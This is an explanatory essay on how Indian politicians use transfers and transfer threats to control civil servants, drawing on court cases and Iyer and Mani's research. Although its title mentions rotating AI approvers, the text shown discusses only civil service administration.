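# Political transfers of civil servants as a means of control, and what they imply for rotating AI approvers

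## What a transfer is and why officials are moved

A transfer is an order that moves a civil servant from one posting to another, usually at the same rank and pay. A posting is the job and place an official holds at a given time, such as the administration of one district or a desk in the finance department of a state capital. Many governments also practise rotation, which means moving people through posts at intervals so that nobody holds one for long. Many transfers are routine personnel management. Transfers matter politically where the law stops elected politicians from sacking or demoting officials, because choosing an official's next posting is then one of the few powers politicians keep over that official.

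Much of the evidence on how politicians use this power comes from India. Its senior administrators have strong constitutional protection and change posts often, and the central government has published their career histories, so researchers can track an officer's posts over decades.

### The Indian Administrative Service

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) is the national corps that fills the senior administrative posts in India's districts, states and central government. It descends from the Indian Civil Service, through which the British ran the country. *Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* (Carnegie Endowment, 2016) counted roughly 4,800 serving officers in January 2015, compared with 3.3 million government employees a year earlier.

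The best-known IAS post is that of district officer, also called collector or district magistrate. The district officer keeps law and order, performs some judicial functions, organises relief after disasters and carries out development programmes (Iyer and Mani, *Traveling Agents*, 2012). The median district had 1.5 million people in 2001. Officers usually reach this post after five to ten years of service, and later move between state departments, state-owned companies and the central government.

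State politicians have almost no say in who joins the Indian Administrative Service (IAS). The Constitution of India, in its part on *Services Under the Union and the States*, requires a Public Service Commission to conduct the entrance examinations. Its members serve fixed six-year terms, and the President can remove one for misbehaviour only after the Supreme Court holds an inquiry. Most IAS officers enter by examination. The rest, at most a third of the officers in a state, are promoted from the state's own civil service.

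A second rule determines which state a new recruit serves in. According to Iyer and Mani, the government assigns recruits in order of rank, starting from the top. A recruit can ask for his home state, but the request fails if that state needs no more officers, if the last officer to go there was also a native, if places there must go to members of disadvantaged groups, or if too many high-ranking recruits have already gone there. Anyone not assigned to his home state goes to the next available state in alphabetical order. Politicians and recruits can't easily manipulate this process, and Iyer and Mani treat the result as close to random.

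Officers then spend most of their careers in the state they drew, and moves between states are extremely rare. So the rule that stops state politicians from choosing their officers at the start also keeps each officer working under that state's governments for decades.

### What the Constitution protects and what it leaves open

Two articles of the Constitution protect a serving officer. Under Article 310 an IAS officer holds office "during the pleasure of the President", the formal head of the central government, not of anyone in the state. Article 311 forbids dismissal or removal by any authority below the one that made the appointment. It also requires an inquiry before any dismissal, removal or "reduction in rank", in which the official must be told the charges and given a reasonable chance to answer them. The exceptions, which are narrow on paper, cover officials with criminal convictions,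 cases where the authority records in writing why an inquiry is not practicable, and cases where the security of the state is at stake.

Iyer and Mani conclude that state politicians cannot dismiss or demote an IAS officer. They also cannot cut an officer's salary, because independent Pay Commissions set pay by rank and promotion in the early years depends on length of service.

None of this covers the officer's posting. The chief secretary, a state's most senior bureaucrat, signs transfer orders and reports directly to the chief minister, the elected head of the state government. Officers can ask for particular posts but, according to Iyer and Mani, have very little power over whether they get them. Ranganathan (2022), in *Debates on Administrative Reform in India*, quotes a 2004 government committee as saying that the chief minister has "the final powers to order transfer of an officer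 before his tenure is over". Rules introduced in 2014 set a minimum term of two years, but governments can override it.

Courts have mostly held that such a move is not a disguised demotion. In *M. Ramanatha Pillai vs. The State of Kerala & Anr* (1973), the Supreme Court of India read Article 311 as a safeguard against only three specific penalties. It held that "rank" means a person's classification in the service, not his particular place within the same cadre (the body of officers he belongs to). An officer moved from a powerful department to a minor one at the same grade and pay has therefore lost no rank in the constitutional sense.

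In that case, Kerala had gone further than a transfer and abolished the post of Vigilance Commissioner while its holder still had years left on a five-year agreement. The judges held that abolishing a post in good faith does not count as "removing" the person in it, but that a government may not use abolition to disguise a punishment.

In later rulings, courts treated transfer as part of the job. In *B. Varadha Rao v. State of Karnataka* (1986), the court called the transfer of an official in a transferable post "an ordinary incident of service" that does not worsen the official's conditions of employment. In another appeal, the Supreme Court of India overturned a High Court ruling that employees moved by their superiors for alleged misbehaviour had been penalised. It held that nobody in a transferable post has a legal right to stay in one place, unless the transfer can be shown to have been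 made in bad faith.

Bad faith is hard to show. The leading example is the Supreme Court of India's *E. P. Royappa vs. State of Tamil Nadu & Anr* (1973). In November 1969 the government of Tamil Nadu promoted Royappa, an IAS officer, to act as chief secretary, the official who signs everyone else's transfer orders. In April 1971 it appointed him to a new temporary post in the same grade, deputy chairman of the State Planning Commission. He went on leave instead. When he returned in June 1972, the government gave him the same post again and, after he objected, created another for him to streamline the sales tax law. Meanwhile, an officer junior to him had become chief secretary. Royappa argued before the Supreme Court that both posts were inferior to his old one and that the chief minister was annoyed with him and wanted him out of the way.

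All five judges dismissed his petition, but for different reasons. Two found the new posts equal to the old in status and responsibility, and saw no discrimination in a move between equal posts. The other three thought the government had never properly compared the duties of the posts and had simply graded each one to suit whoever was about to occupy it. They still ruled against Royappa because he had accepted the first post as equivalent in an earlier letter and had not proved that the second was inferior, though on its face it seemed so to them. His type of petition also required the infringement of a fundamental right, and they held that a breach of the pay rules did not infringe one.

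The three judges held that the officer had not met the burden of proving bad faith, which they described as very heavy. They added that a court would strike down a declaration that two posts were equivalent if it were only a pretext for displacing an officer. Officers therefore have real protection, but to use it they have to prove the motive behind a decision the chief minister was entitled to make.

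### Why governments move officials

Distrust is the oldest of the legitimate reasons governments have for moving officials. An official who stays in one place for years makes friends, comes to owe and be owed favours, and learns who will pay for a licence. Ranganathan traces India's periodic transfers to this worry. The First Administrative Reforms Commission, an official inquiry that reported on personnel in 1969, found that rulers had introduced the practice to stop officials from gaining personal influence at the rulers' expense, and that officers used to move every three or four years. The commission thought the practice "antiquated" because a government no longer needed to suspect its employees. It wanted to keep periodic transfers only for posts with regulatory duties, and to make them an exception in development work, where officers need time with the programmes and communities they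 serve.

Later bodies kept some of this distrust of local ties. The Fifth Central Pay Commission, which reported in 1997, proposed terms of three to five years for ordinary posts but only two to three for "sensitive" ones, where an official has more chance to develop vested interests. Ranganathan points out that neither this commission nor the later ones explained how they chose their numbers. Even the shortest term proposed was two years, so the fear of local ties does not support moving an officer after eight months.

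A second reason for transfers is to give officers broad experience. IAS officers are generalists, and an officer who will one day head a department or advise a cabinet needs to have run a district and worked in several fields. Two of the judges in the Royappa case made a version of this argument, writing that governments use officers in different posts to put the best available talent where it fits. This reason also supports moving officers over the course of a career, but not too quickly, because an officer who leaves a post before learning the work gains little from it.

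The third reason is vacancies, which can arise at any time. When an officer retires, falls ill or moves to the central government, another officer fills the post, and that officer's old post must then be filled. Basu and Majumdar (2026), in *How vacancies and relentless reshuffles are weakening India's administrative backbone*, report that nearly 1,300 of 6,877 authorised IAS posts were vacant in January 2024. They argue that shortages lead to more transfers, because the remaining officers hold several jobs and governments then move people again to spread the work or to reward overburdened loyalists. This is plausible, but theirs is an opinion article and does not estimate how many transfers happen this way.

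Critics of political transfers accept that some transfers are needed. Vaishnav and Khosla (2016), in *Politician-Bureaucrat Ties Far More Complicated Than Perceived*, want legislation against politically motivated transfers but allow that others may be necessary "for wholly legitimate reasons". *The Civil Services as Scapegoat* (2019), an article in the *Indian Journal of Public Administration*, criticizes the mass transfers that followed changes of government in three states in December 2018, but calls transfers a normal part of a civil servant's career.

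The three reasons leave very different amounts of room for choice. To guard against local ties, a government could move officers on fixed dates to posts drawn by lot, and nobody would have to make a decision about any particular officer. But vacancies arise at unpredictable times, and someone has to choose who fills them. A chief minister who wants to remove an awkward district officer can nearly always point to an empty post that needs a capable person.

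### How often officers move, and what the numbers can prove

Iyer and Mani describe earlier research on these transfers, including Frank de Zwart's book *The Bureaucratic Merry-Go-Round* (1994), as mostly descriptive. They assembled the career histories of 2,802 officers who had entered by examination and were still serving in 19 large states in October 2005. Between 1980 and 2004, an officer had a 53% chance of being transferred in any year, and the average stay in a post was 16 months. Only 56% of district officers spent more than a year in the job.

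Iyer and Mani's 53% includes promotions as well as sideways moves, because they counted a transfer whenever an officer started a new post during the year. They counted two moves in the same year as one, which lowers the figure. Neither choice much affects the conclusion that transfers are frequent, and official counts agree with it. Ranganathan cites the Second Administrative Reforms Commission, which reported in 2008 that between 1986 and 2006 some 48% to 60% of IAS officers had spent less than a year in their postings, and that the share with more than three years never reached 10%.

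Ordinary retirements cannot account for movement on this scale. Basu and Majumdar put departures from the service at about 160 a year, out of some 5,600 officers in post. If 53% of officers still moved each year, there would be nearly 3,000 transfers, or about 18 for every departure. Leave, promotions and spells in the central government also open up posts, but it is unlikely that each retirement leads to 18 moves.

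Transfers have not obviously become less frequent since. Basu and Majumdar report that the most senior IAS officers average 10 months per posting in Kerala and 11 in Haryana. They also cite the extreme case of Ashok Khemka, who was transferred 57 times in 34 years, or about once every seven months.

Officials were also moved often under colonial rule, which is a reason to hesitate before treating frequent transfers as proof that politicians have captured the service. Iyer and Mani cite the historian David Potter's finding that two-thirds of district officers in 1936 had held their posts for less than a year. They also quote David Gilmour's account of a Colonel Tweedie, who between 1879 and 1885 did three stints in Gwalior, two in Baghdad, two in Ajmer, one in Jodhpur and two as a political officer during the war in Afghanistan.

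Potter's figure seems to measure how long officers had been in post at one moment, not how long they eventually stayed, so it makes transfers look more frequent than they were. If every officer served 18 months, and start dates were spread evenly through the year, a count on any day would find two-thirds of them in their first year. Under the old norm of three to four years, the same count would find only a quarter to a third. District officers in 1936 were therefore moved at least twice as often as the norm required, and probably no less often than their successors half a century later.

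The British still ruled India in 1936, and there were no elected chief ministers who might want pliable district officers, so the party politics that Indians now blame for transfers did not cause that turnover. The colonial government may still have used transfers for control, since the First Administrative Reforms Commission said the system was meant to keep officials from gathering personal influence. But the transfer rate alone cannot show whether politicians are using transfers to control officials. The rate can be high for other reasons, as it was in 1936, and it can be low because officers who do as they are told give nobody a reason to move them.

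Better evidence has to come from patterns in when officials are moved, which officials are moved, and where they are sent. Iyer and Mani found that transfers rise when a new chief minister takes office, which neither a fixed rotation schedule nor a run of retirements would explain. The scheduler is whoever decides who holds which post, and when. The accepted reasons for moving officials usually leave the scheduler free to choose both the person and the date.

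## Rewarding and demoting officials through the importance of their posts

A chief minister's freedom to choose who goes where matters because posts of the same rank differ, and officers care a great deal about which one they get. Iyer and Mani give the example of a move from the Department of Finance to the Department of Youth Affairs, which most officers would see as a demotion even though the courts would not. In a similar case in March 2026, the Kerala government moved B. Ashok, a senior IAS officer, from the Agriculture Department to Sainik Welfare, a department for former soldiers, and gave him Youth Affairs as an extra responsibility. Kerala Kaumudi (2026), a regional newspaper, called the new department less important and noted that Ashok had won a tribunal ruling against the government over its transfers and appointments of IAS officers. The government may have had other reasons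 for moving him, since he had already spent three and a half years in Agriculture, longer than most officers get.

In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani base a theory of political control on this preference for some posts over others. In their theory, the politician's only power over officers is to decide which ones get the posts everyone wants.

### How the model works

The model has two parties and three periods. In the first period, junior officers join the service, each with some initial ability and a leaning towards one party. To get ahead, an officer can either become an expert, which takes less effort for abler officers, or cultivate politicians of the party he leans towards, which takes no effort in the model. By the second period, every officer is therefore either skilled or loyal to one of the parties, and the politician in office assigns the posts. In the third period, that politician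 may lose power, and a successor from the other party then reassigns the posts.

Posts are either important or unimportant, and there are too few important ones for every officer to have one. An officer in an unimportant post gets no satisfaction from it and produces nothing of value. The politician fills the important posts in the way that suits him best.

The politician wants as much output as possible under his own control, which can mean accepting less output overall. Iyer and Mani give the example of a district with money for seven new schools. An officer loyal to the ruling party builds all seven where the politician wants them. An officer loyal to the other party may disagree with him about every site. A skilled officer builds schools where the need is greatest, and the politician will prefer only some of those places. The same reasoning holds if "control" means diverting public money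 to the politician, because a loyal officer hands over all of it and a skilled one only a part.

Formally, the politician maximises the sum of n × s × y over the three types of officer. Here n is the number of officers of a type in important posts, y is what each of them produces, and s is the share of it that he controls. The share s is 1 for his own loyalists, 0 for the other party's loyalists, and somewhere in between for skilled officers.

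Now count a loyalist's output as 1 and a skilled officer's as 1 + θ, where θ (theta) is the productivity advantage that comes with skill. The politician gets 1 from a loyalist and s(1 + θ) from a skilled officer, so he gives the skilled officer an important post only if

s(1 + θ) ≥ 1, which is the same as θ ≥ 1/s − 1.

Suppose s is 0.7. Then 1/s − 1 is about 0.43, and any skilled officer with a smaller advantage than that loses the post to a less productive loyalist. For example, say the loyalist would build seven schools, all where the politician wants them. With the same money, the skilled officer would have to build ten for the politician to expect seven in the places he prefers. If she can build only nine, he can expect about six in those places, so he appoints the loyalist and the district gets two fewer schools.

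The loss depends heavily on s. If politicians control 90% of what skilled officers do, they pass over only those whose productivity advantage, θ, is below 0.11. If they control half, a skilled officer must be twice as productive as a loyalist to be chosen. Almost nobody would meet that standard, because Iyer and Mani let θ vary evenly between 0 and 1. They do not estimate s, and 0.7 is only an example. A politician who cared only about total output would always prefer the skilled officer, and so would have no reason to move anybody after a change of government.

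Junior officers foresee all this when they choose between skill and loyalty. An officer becomes an expert only if the lifetime value of being skilled exceeds that of being loyal by enough to outweigh the effort. Because the effort is less of a burden for abler officers, those above a certain initial ability choose skill and the rest choose loyalty.

That cut-off depends on the rule for handing out posts. With s at 0.7, an officer who invests in skill has about a 57% chance of being productive enough for an important post, which she then keeps whichever party governs. A loyalist holds important posts only while his own party is in power. If the parties take equal turns, that is at most half the time, so skill has a slight advantage and only officers who find it easy to acquire will invest in it. If one party governs nine years in ten, an officer who leans towards it may do much better by staying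 loyal. These figures are simple arithmetic on the model's assumptions and do not appear in the article, but Iyer and Mani reach the same conclusion, that too few officers invest in skill because loyalty leads to the same posts.

When the other party takes power, the new politician removes his rival's loyalists from the important posts and puts his own there. Skilled officers who already hold important posts stay, because either party would have chosen them. Iyer and Mani therefore expected to find that:

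- governments move more officers after a change of politician;
- skilled officers move less than others at such times;
- the posts of skilled officers vary less in importance over a career;
- officers of high initial ability invest more in expertise.

Officers in this model choose skill or loyalty once, at the start of their careers, and the politician sorts them into posts afterwards. No officer behaves differently to keep a post, so the model leaves out cases where a chief minister gets what he wants by threatening an officer with a transfer and never orders it.

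### How Iyer and Mani measured importance and skill

To test these predictions, Iyer and Mani used the career histories of the same 2,802 officers in 19 states. To learn which posts officers wanted, they interviewed several IAS officers and counted a department as important if most of those who rated it considered it important. Nine of fifty departments qualified: Finance, Home, Health, Public Works, Irrigation, Urban Development, Industries, the department for food and other civil supplies, and the one that collects excise and sales taxes. They also counted every district officer's post and every central government post as important.

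Officers wanted these posts for different reasons. Home is responsible for law and order, Finance controls the budgets of all the other departments, and Sales Tax gives an officer access to a lot of state funds. Education was not on the list, although it takes up to a fifth of state spending. Iyer and Mani think this is because most of its money goes to teachers' salaries, leaving officers little to decide. Personal gain may be part of the appeal of important posts. Chaudhary and Yuan (2021) found in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* that officers' property holdings grew faster after they moved to an important ministry.

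Officers' opinions are the right thing to measure, because a post works as a reward only if officers want it. But the measure is crude. When Iyer and Mani circulated a draft in 2007, they had ratings for only three states (Uttar Pradesh, Kerala and Andhra Pradesh) and were still refining them. The published article applies a single list to 19 states over 25 years, though a department that matters in one state may not matter in another. The list also groups posts only as important or unimportant, which hides differences within each group. Ashok's move from Agriculture to Sainik Welfare would count as a transfer between two unimportant posts, because Agriculture is not on the list.

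By this measure, officers spent 51% of their time in important posts. Only about two-fifths of transfers moved an officer between an important post and an unimportant one. The rest were between posts of similar importance, and such transfers would have no purpose in the model. Some of them must have been demotions or rewards that the list is too coarse to show, but nobody knows how many.

Iyer and Mani measured ability by each officer's rank among recruits of the same year after the entrance examination and initial training. The rank was set before the officer's first real post, so no chief minister can have influenced it. About 23% of the officers ranked in the top twenty of their cohort.

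But rank measures the ability an officer started with, while the model's predictions about transfers concern the skill an officer later acquired. Iyer and Mani therefore checked whether high-ranked officers went on to invest more in expertise. They looked especially at foreign training, because officers have to arrange the courses, funding and leave themselves. Officers ranked in the top thirty spent about two weeks more in foreign training than others in their cohort; the average was 16 weeks. They also spent more time in training overall, but that difference was not statistically significant.

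About twenty years into a career, senior bureaucrats review each officer and decide who is eligible for high posts in the central government. Around 65% of the officers recruited between 1979 and 1987 were judged eligible. Officers initially ranked in the top twenty were 14 percentage points more likely to be judged eligible than others, and those with more foreign training also did better. However, controlling for foreign training hardly reduces the advantage of a high initial rank. Iyer and Mani take this to mean that foreign training captures only part of an officer's investment in expertise. Alternatively, officers who do well in the entrance examination may simply be able people who would have impressed their seniors twenty years later without deliberately choosing skill over loyalty.

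### Who moves when a new chief minister arrives

Iyer and Mani compared each officer's chance of a transfer in years when a new chief minister took office with the same officer's chance in other years. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between officers who move often and those who don't. The table gives the rise in the yearly chance of a transfer, compared with an average chance of 53%.

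| Change of chief minister, or type of transfer | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any new chief minister | 5.1 |
| New chief minister and new ruling party | 7.6 |
| New chief minister, same ruling party | 3.7 |
| New chief minister after an election | 5.5 |
| New chief minister without an election | 4.7 |
| Any new chief minister, transfers without promotion | 4.6 |
| Any new chief minister, transfers with promotion | 0.4 (not statistically significant) |

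Transfers rose almost as much when a chief minister changed because a coalition collapsed without warning as they did after an election. This matters because administrators know when an election is due and could save up routine moves until the new government arrives, which they can't do before an unexpected collapse. Nearly all the extra transfers were sideways moves, so the new governments were not just working through a list of overdue promotions.

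Most of the extra transfers came in the first four months after a new chief minister took over. Iyer and Mani (2007), in *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?*, had found much the same pattern in monthly data on elections. An officer's chance of a transfer was 4.9% in an ordinary month and 2.7 percentage points higher in the month after a state election. They found no rise in the months before, which counts against the idea that outgoing governments were installing friendly officers to run the vote.

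In another check in their 2007 draft, Iyer and Mani found that a new chief minister had no effect on moves to posts in the central government, where chief ministers have little authority. All the extra movement was in state and district posts. They also found a much stronger effect in the 1990s than in the 1980s. The Congress party lost its dominance in that period and new regional parties rose, which would have left more chief ministers with officers loyal to somebody else. But the earlier data are less complete, which may explain part of the difference.

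Governments still reshuffle officers after taking power. *Governance Shuffle*, an opinion article (Mehta, 2025), describes a wave of transfers in Telangana after the government changed in 2023, in which some officers moved on after five or six months. The news site ThePrint reports that in Madhya Pradesh, the new government of Mohan Yadav removed officers who had held key portfolios under his predecessor, Shivraj Singh Chouhan. Both men belong to the Bharatiya Janata Party, so party loyalty alone can't explain those removals.

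The evidence that new chief ministers cause transfers is strong, but they account for only a small share of all transfers. A new chief minister took office in about a third of the years that Iyer and Mani studied. A 5-point rise in the transfer rate in those years adds about 1.6 points to the average, or roughly 3% of all transfers. In the model, nobody moves while the government stays in power, but in India about half of the officers move every year. Sitting chief ministers surely move some of them for political reasons too, but this comparison can't separate those moves from routine ones.

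Officers who had ranked in the top twenty of their cohort moved less than others when the chief minister changed. A new chief minister raised the chance of a transfer by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rise was 2.2 points smaller for these officers. Iyer and Mani describe this as a 45% lower transfer probability, but the 45% is relative to the 4.9-point rise. A high-ranked officer's total chance of a transfer in such a year was about 56%, compared with 58% for others, so good marks gave very little protection against transfers in general.

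About 2 of those 2.2 points came from moves between posts of different importance. When power changed hands, able officers were thus less likely to move between important and unimportant posts, in either direction. The model predicts this pattern, which is more specific than a general tendency to leave good officers alone. But the result depends somewhat on the cutoff for ability. The reduction in all transfers was half as large for the top thirty as for the top twenty, and not statistically significant. For the top ten, it was similar in size to that for the top twenty but less certain.

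Working in one's home state affected the chance of a transfer more than rank did, and in the opposite direction. When the chief minister changed, officers serving in their home state were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be transferred than outsiders. Iyer and Mani suggest that natives may find it easier to form ties with local politicians, though they also learn about local conditions faster. If many form such ties, a new government has more reason to move them, which is consistent with the model.

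### The rewards of loyalty

Loyalty is harder to observe than an examination rank, so Iyer and Mani used caste as a stand-in. Caste is a hereditary social group, and in the 1990s most parties in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh appealed to voters along caste lines. Iyer and Mani obtained the caste of 80% of the officers recruited by examination who served there or in Uttarakhand, which split off from Uttar Pradesh in 2000. They matched each party to the groups that supported it: the Samajwadi Party to Yadavs, "backward castes" and Muslims; the Bahujan Samaj Party to the Scheduled Castes, the groups at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy; and the Bharatiya Janata Party to the upper castes.

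Officers were nearly 7 percentage points more likely to hold an important post when their caste formed part of the base of the chief minister's party. This again compares different years in the same officer's career. Better qualifications among officers of one caste can't explain the difference, because an officer's qualifications don't change when a different party wins.

It is less clear what the chief ministers were rewarding. In the model, an officer earns an important post by cultivating a party. But a chief minister might also favour an officer of the right caste out of solidarity, or to please voters, even if the officer has done nothing to earn the post. The result therefore shows that political affinity helps officers get important posts, but leaves open whether they try to acquire it. It also comes from only two states, in a decade when caste dominated politics there, so the 7-point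 figure may not apply elsewhere.

If loyalty is a real alternative to skill, officers who start out more able should not have much better careers overall. Iyer and Mani found that officers from the top twenty spent about the same share of their careers in important posts as lower-ranked officers. The estimated difference was 0.7 percentage points in favour of the top twenty, and the margin of error makes an advantage of more than about 3 points unlikely. Women, by comparison, spent 5.5 percentage points less of their careers in important posts than men.

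Officers' rank in an examination taken in their twenties predicts which of them pass the review for senior central posts twenty years later. This counts against the objection that the result above means little because such an early examination is a poor guide to later performance. Senior bureaucrats evidently saw something in the higher-ranked officers that did not bring them better posts over their careers as a whole.

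Vaishnav and Khosla's *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* concludes that the best officers do not always hold important positions and that officers can also succeed through loyalty. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion, but not a claim that chief ministers prefer mediocre officers, since able officers got important posts about as often as everyone else.

The idea that politicians' choices discourage officers from learning their jobs has less support. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) suggests that the rewards of loyalty might explain why junior officers often invest too little in skills. Iyer and Mani show that able officers train somewhat more than others, but their data include no officers for whom loyalty goes unrewarded, so they cannot tell how much officers would train if only skill counted. Their model predicts that officers invest too little in skills, and their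 data are consistent with that prediction but do not test it directly.

### Team-building or political control

The transfers that follow a change of chief minister could have an innocent explanation. A new boss often brings in people he knows and works well with, and the organisation may run better as a result. A new chief minister may also try officers in different posts to find out where each does best. If either were the main reason, the extra transfers would not be a sign of political control and might even be good for the state.

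Iyer and Mani tried to rule this out by looking at district officers, whose work brings them into contact with local politicians. A district contains on average ten state legislative constituencies. If the legislators elected there belong to the chief minister's party, he already has people in the district to look after his interests. Iyer and Mani asked whether he then cares less about having a loyal district officer.

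A chief minister may need both a friendly legislator and a friendly officer to get anything done, in which case he should move more officers in districts that his party represents. If one of them is enough, he should instead concentrate transfers in districts where he has no legislators. Team-building gives him no obvious reason to treat the districts differently, because an officer he works well with is useful everywhere.

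The study covered 356 districts from 1985 to 2004. When a new chief minister took office, the yearly chance of a new district officer rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The rise was 13.8 points in districts where no local legislator belonged to the chief minister's party, and 3.7 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, where all of them did.

The pattern was stronger when the ruling party changed along with the chief minister. The rise was then about 23 points in districts with no legislators from the new ruling party and 7.5 points in districts where every legislator belonged to it. When a new chief minister came from the party already in power, Iyer and Mani found no significant increase in district transfers and no sign that local legislators mattered. They also checked that the result did not simply reflect how many sitting legislators had lost their seats.

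This is the article's best evidence that chief ministers use transfers for political control. They apparently treat a loyal officer as a substitute for a loyal legislator, and it is hard to see why a chief minister who only wanted the best administrator for each district would do that. The pattern also doesn't suggest that they are trying officers out in different posts, since they would have no reason to do so mainly in districts that vote for the other side. Such trials would probably involve junior officers, whose talents are still unknown, but in the wider data new chief ministers were more likely to move experienced ones.

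The test does not entirely rule out team-building, because Iyer and Mani assume that a good working relationship has the same benefit in every district. That assumption seems reasonable for most purposes. But a chief minister with no party colleagues in a district also has fewer people to tell him what is going on there, so he may have good administrative reasons to want an officer he knows and trusts.

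Iyer and Mani offered another reading in their 2007 draft. Local legislators may have their own preferences for who runs the district, and a chief minister may defer to legislators from his own party while imposing his choice elsewhere. That would still be political control, but legislators would exercise it in some districts.

The test also covers only district officers, who hold about 7% of all posts. Across the whole service, transfers did rise when a new chief minister came from the same party, by a statistically significant 3.7 points. Iyer and Mani's explanation is that officers are loyal partly to a party and partly to a person. But transfers would also rise if new chief ministers were assembling teams in the state capital, where they work with senior officers every day. In their draft, they reported that chief secretaries and finance secretaries were particularly likely to move, which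 fits both explanations.

Even in the districts, the lack of a significant rise under a new chief minister of the same party is weak evidence, because the estimate was 4.9 points with a margin of error of more than 8 points. The political explanation is therefore convincing for district officers when a different party takes power, but much less certain for everyone else.

### Effects on public services

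Iyer and Mani checked whether public services were worse in districts with more politically induced transfers, as one would expect if politicians put loyalty ahead of skill. They counted a transfer as politically induced if the district officer changed in the same year as the chief minister. They looked first at two programmes that district officers help to carry out. Districts with more and fewer of these transfers did not differ significantly in the share of children fully vaccinated in 2001 or the share of road projects finished by June 2007.

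The result for vaccinations is fairly precise. It implies that if a district's yearly chance of a political transfer was 10 percentage points higher than another's, their vaccination rates differed by no more than about 1.5 points. On average, 58% of children were fully vaccinated. The result for roads is much less precise. For projects approved in 2000, the same difference in transfers could have been associated with a completion rate anywhere from 2 points lower to 5 points higher.

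Poverty was the exception. Between 1987 and 1999 the poverty rate fell by about 13 percentage points in the average district, but by 0.9 points less in districts where the chance of a political transfer was 10 points higher. This difference was barely significant by a lenient standard. From 1993 to 1999 it was similar in size but not significant even by that standard. Something else, such as a violent conflict or a failing local economy, might have both slowed the fall in poverty and unsettled the district's politics. Iyer and Mani call their results "suggestive rather than conclusive". The Carnegie Endowment also calls the evidence suggestive but then describes it as "indicating lasting damage to policy outcomes", which is more than a single weak correlation can support.

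The results for roads and vaccinations also do not mean that political control is harmless. If chief ministers move officers mainly where they lack a friendly legislator, districts with few transfers are also under political control, through their legislators. Iyer and Mani point out that, on their theory, districts with many transfers and districts with few need not differ at all.

Counting transfers also misses much of the harm that the model predicts. Giving an important post to a loyalist when a skilled officer would have done more with it harms the public just as much if the loyalist stays for five years. If the prospect of such appointments discourages junior officers from learning their work, every district in the state gets less capable officers, including those where nobody has moved.

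## Threatening to move officials from places they want to stay

A politician can also control an officer without moving her. Suppose a land officer lives with her family in her home town, and a local legislator asks her to approve an application she should reject. If she thinks he will have her sent to a remote district for refusing, she may approve it. He then has no reason to move her, and her career record will show only a long stay in one post.

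### When a threat is enough

The officer has to compare two costs. Granting the favour costs her something, because an investigator may catch her and because she may think it wrong. Refusing puts a post she likes at risk. She complies if

c < p × (V − A)

where c is the cost to her of granting the favour, p is the chance that refusing brings a transfer, V is the value to her of her present post, and A is the value of the post she would get instead.

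Suppose the official values her present post at 100 and the remote one at 40, so a transfer would leave her 60 worse off. If granting the favour would leave her 20 worse off, she complies whenever she thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-three chance of a transfer.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such officers, each faces one improper request. Doing the favour counts as a loss of 20 for 90 of them and 50 for the other ten, who have stronger scruples. The table uses the same invented numbers to show the results for three levels of threat.

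| Chance that refusal brings a transfer | Expected loss from refusing | Officers who comply | Officers transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% | 30 | 90 | 5 |
| 90% | 54 | 100 | 0 |

A legislator whom every officer obeys has no need to transfer anyone, so judging these three legislators by their transfers would make the weakest seem to have the most control. A low count doesn't prove that officers are under threat either, because a legislator who asks for no favours also has nobody to punish. To tell whether officers are under threat, a researcher has to find out what they expect to happen if they refuse, or examine their decisions.

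Officers also have to believe the threat. Moving an officer who has already refused a favour won't make her grant it, but the legislator still has reason to move her, because her successor may be more obliging and her colleagues will notice. A transfer is also easy for him to arrange if he has influence over whoever signs the orders, since the courts rarely stop one.

The condition assumes that an officer who complies gets to stay. Where governments move many people anyway, complying protects her less. Suppose she has a 50% chance of a transfer if she grants the favour and a 90% chance if she refuses. Refusing then raises her risk by only 40 percentage points, so her expected loss from refusing is 24 instead of 54. She would still grant a favour if doing so meant a loss of 20, but her more scrupulous colleagues would now refuse. Constant reshuffling can therefore weaken this kind of control,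 which works best on officials who expect a long stay if they comply.

### Why the preference for home matters

A politician can threaten officials with a transfer only if they have a post they want to keep. If all officials want the same few important posts, most will never hold one, so a politician can offer those posts as rewards but can't threaten most officials with losing them. Officials can differ, however, in where they want to live. One wants to stay in the north of a state because her parents live there, and another wants to stay in the south for the same reason. A politician can post both where they want to be and then threaten to move them.

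In a working paper, *Bureaucrat Assignments as Instruments of Political Control*, Anustubh Agnihotri, Aditya Dasgupta and Devesh Kapur distinguish two ways politicians use postings. According to ThePrint's summary of their theory, politicians use postings as "carrots" when officials agree about which posts are best. When officials' preferences differ, for instance because each wants to be near home, politicians use postings as "sticks" by giving officials the places they want and threatening to move them somewhere worse. Each carrot uses up a scarce post, while a stick uses up none as long as officials give in.

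To threaten officials with transfers, a politician has to know where each one wants to be posted, and officials who expect him to exploit a preference have good reason to hide it. But wanting to stay near home is hard to hide, because colleagues usually know where an official comes from and where the family lives.

Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur studied 509 tehsildars in 173 districts across 33 of India's states and union territories. A tehsildar is a state official who runs the land office of a tehsil, one of India's more than 6,000 sub-districts. Tehsildars keep land records, maintain titles, issue certificates and deal with disputes. They enter the service by examination, and civil service laws give them some protection against dismissal but little against transfer.

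Tehsildars also have power over the conversion of farmland to industrial, commercial or residential use. Farmland is relatively cheap, and its price tends to rise sharply once the owner may build on it, so developers have a lot to gain from a tehsildar's approval. According to the working paper, developers give campaign money to politicians in return for their help, and politicians press tehsildars to approve the conversions. The three researchers estimate from satellite data that about 19,452 square kilometres of rural land became built-up each year between 2015 and 2020. That figure looks high, since it would amount to about 3% of the country in five years, but even a fraction of that land would be worth a great deal to developers.

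According to the working paper, officials across Indian services and levels of government strongly prefer particular places, mostly near home and with urban amenities, and would give up part of their income to be posted there. This makes V − A large, and Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur conclude that the threat of transfer compels even honest officers to bend land rules.

This account rests on press coverage of a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. ThePrint gives no estimate of how many more conversions tehsildars approve when they fear a transfer, or of how much income they would forgo to stay near home. The study offers a plausible explanation of how politicians put pressure on land officers, but its claim about honest officers needs stronger support.

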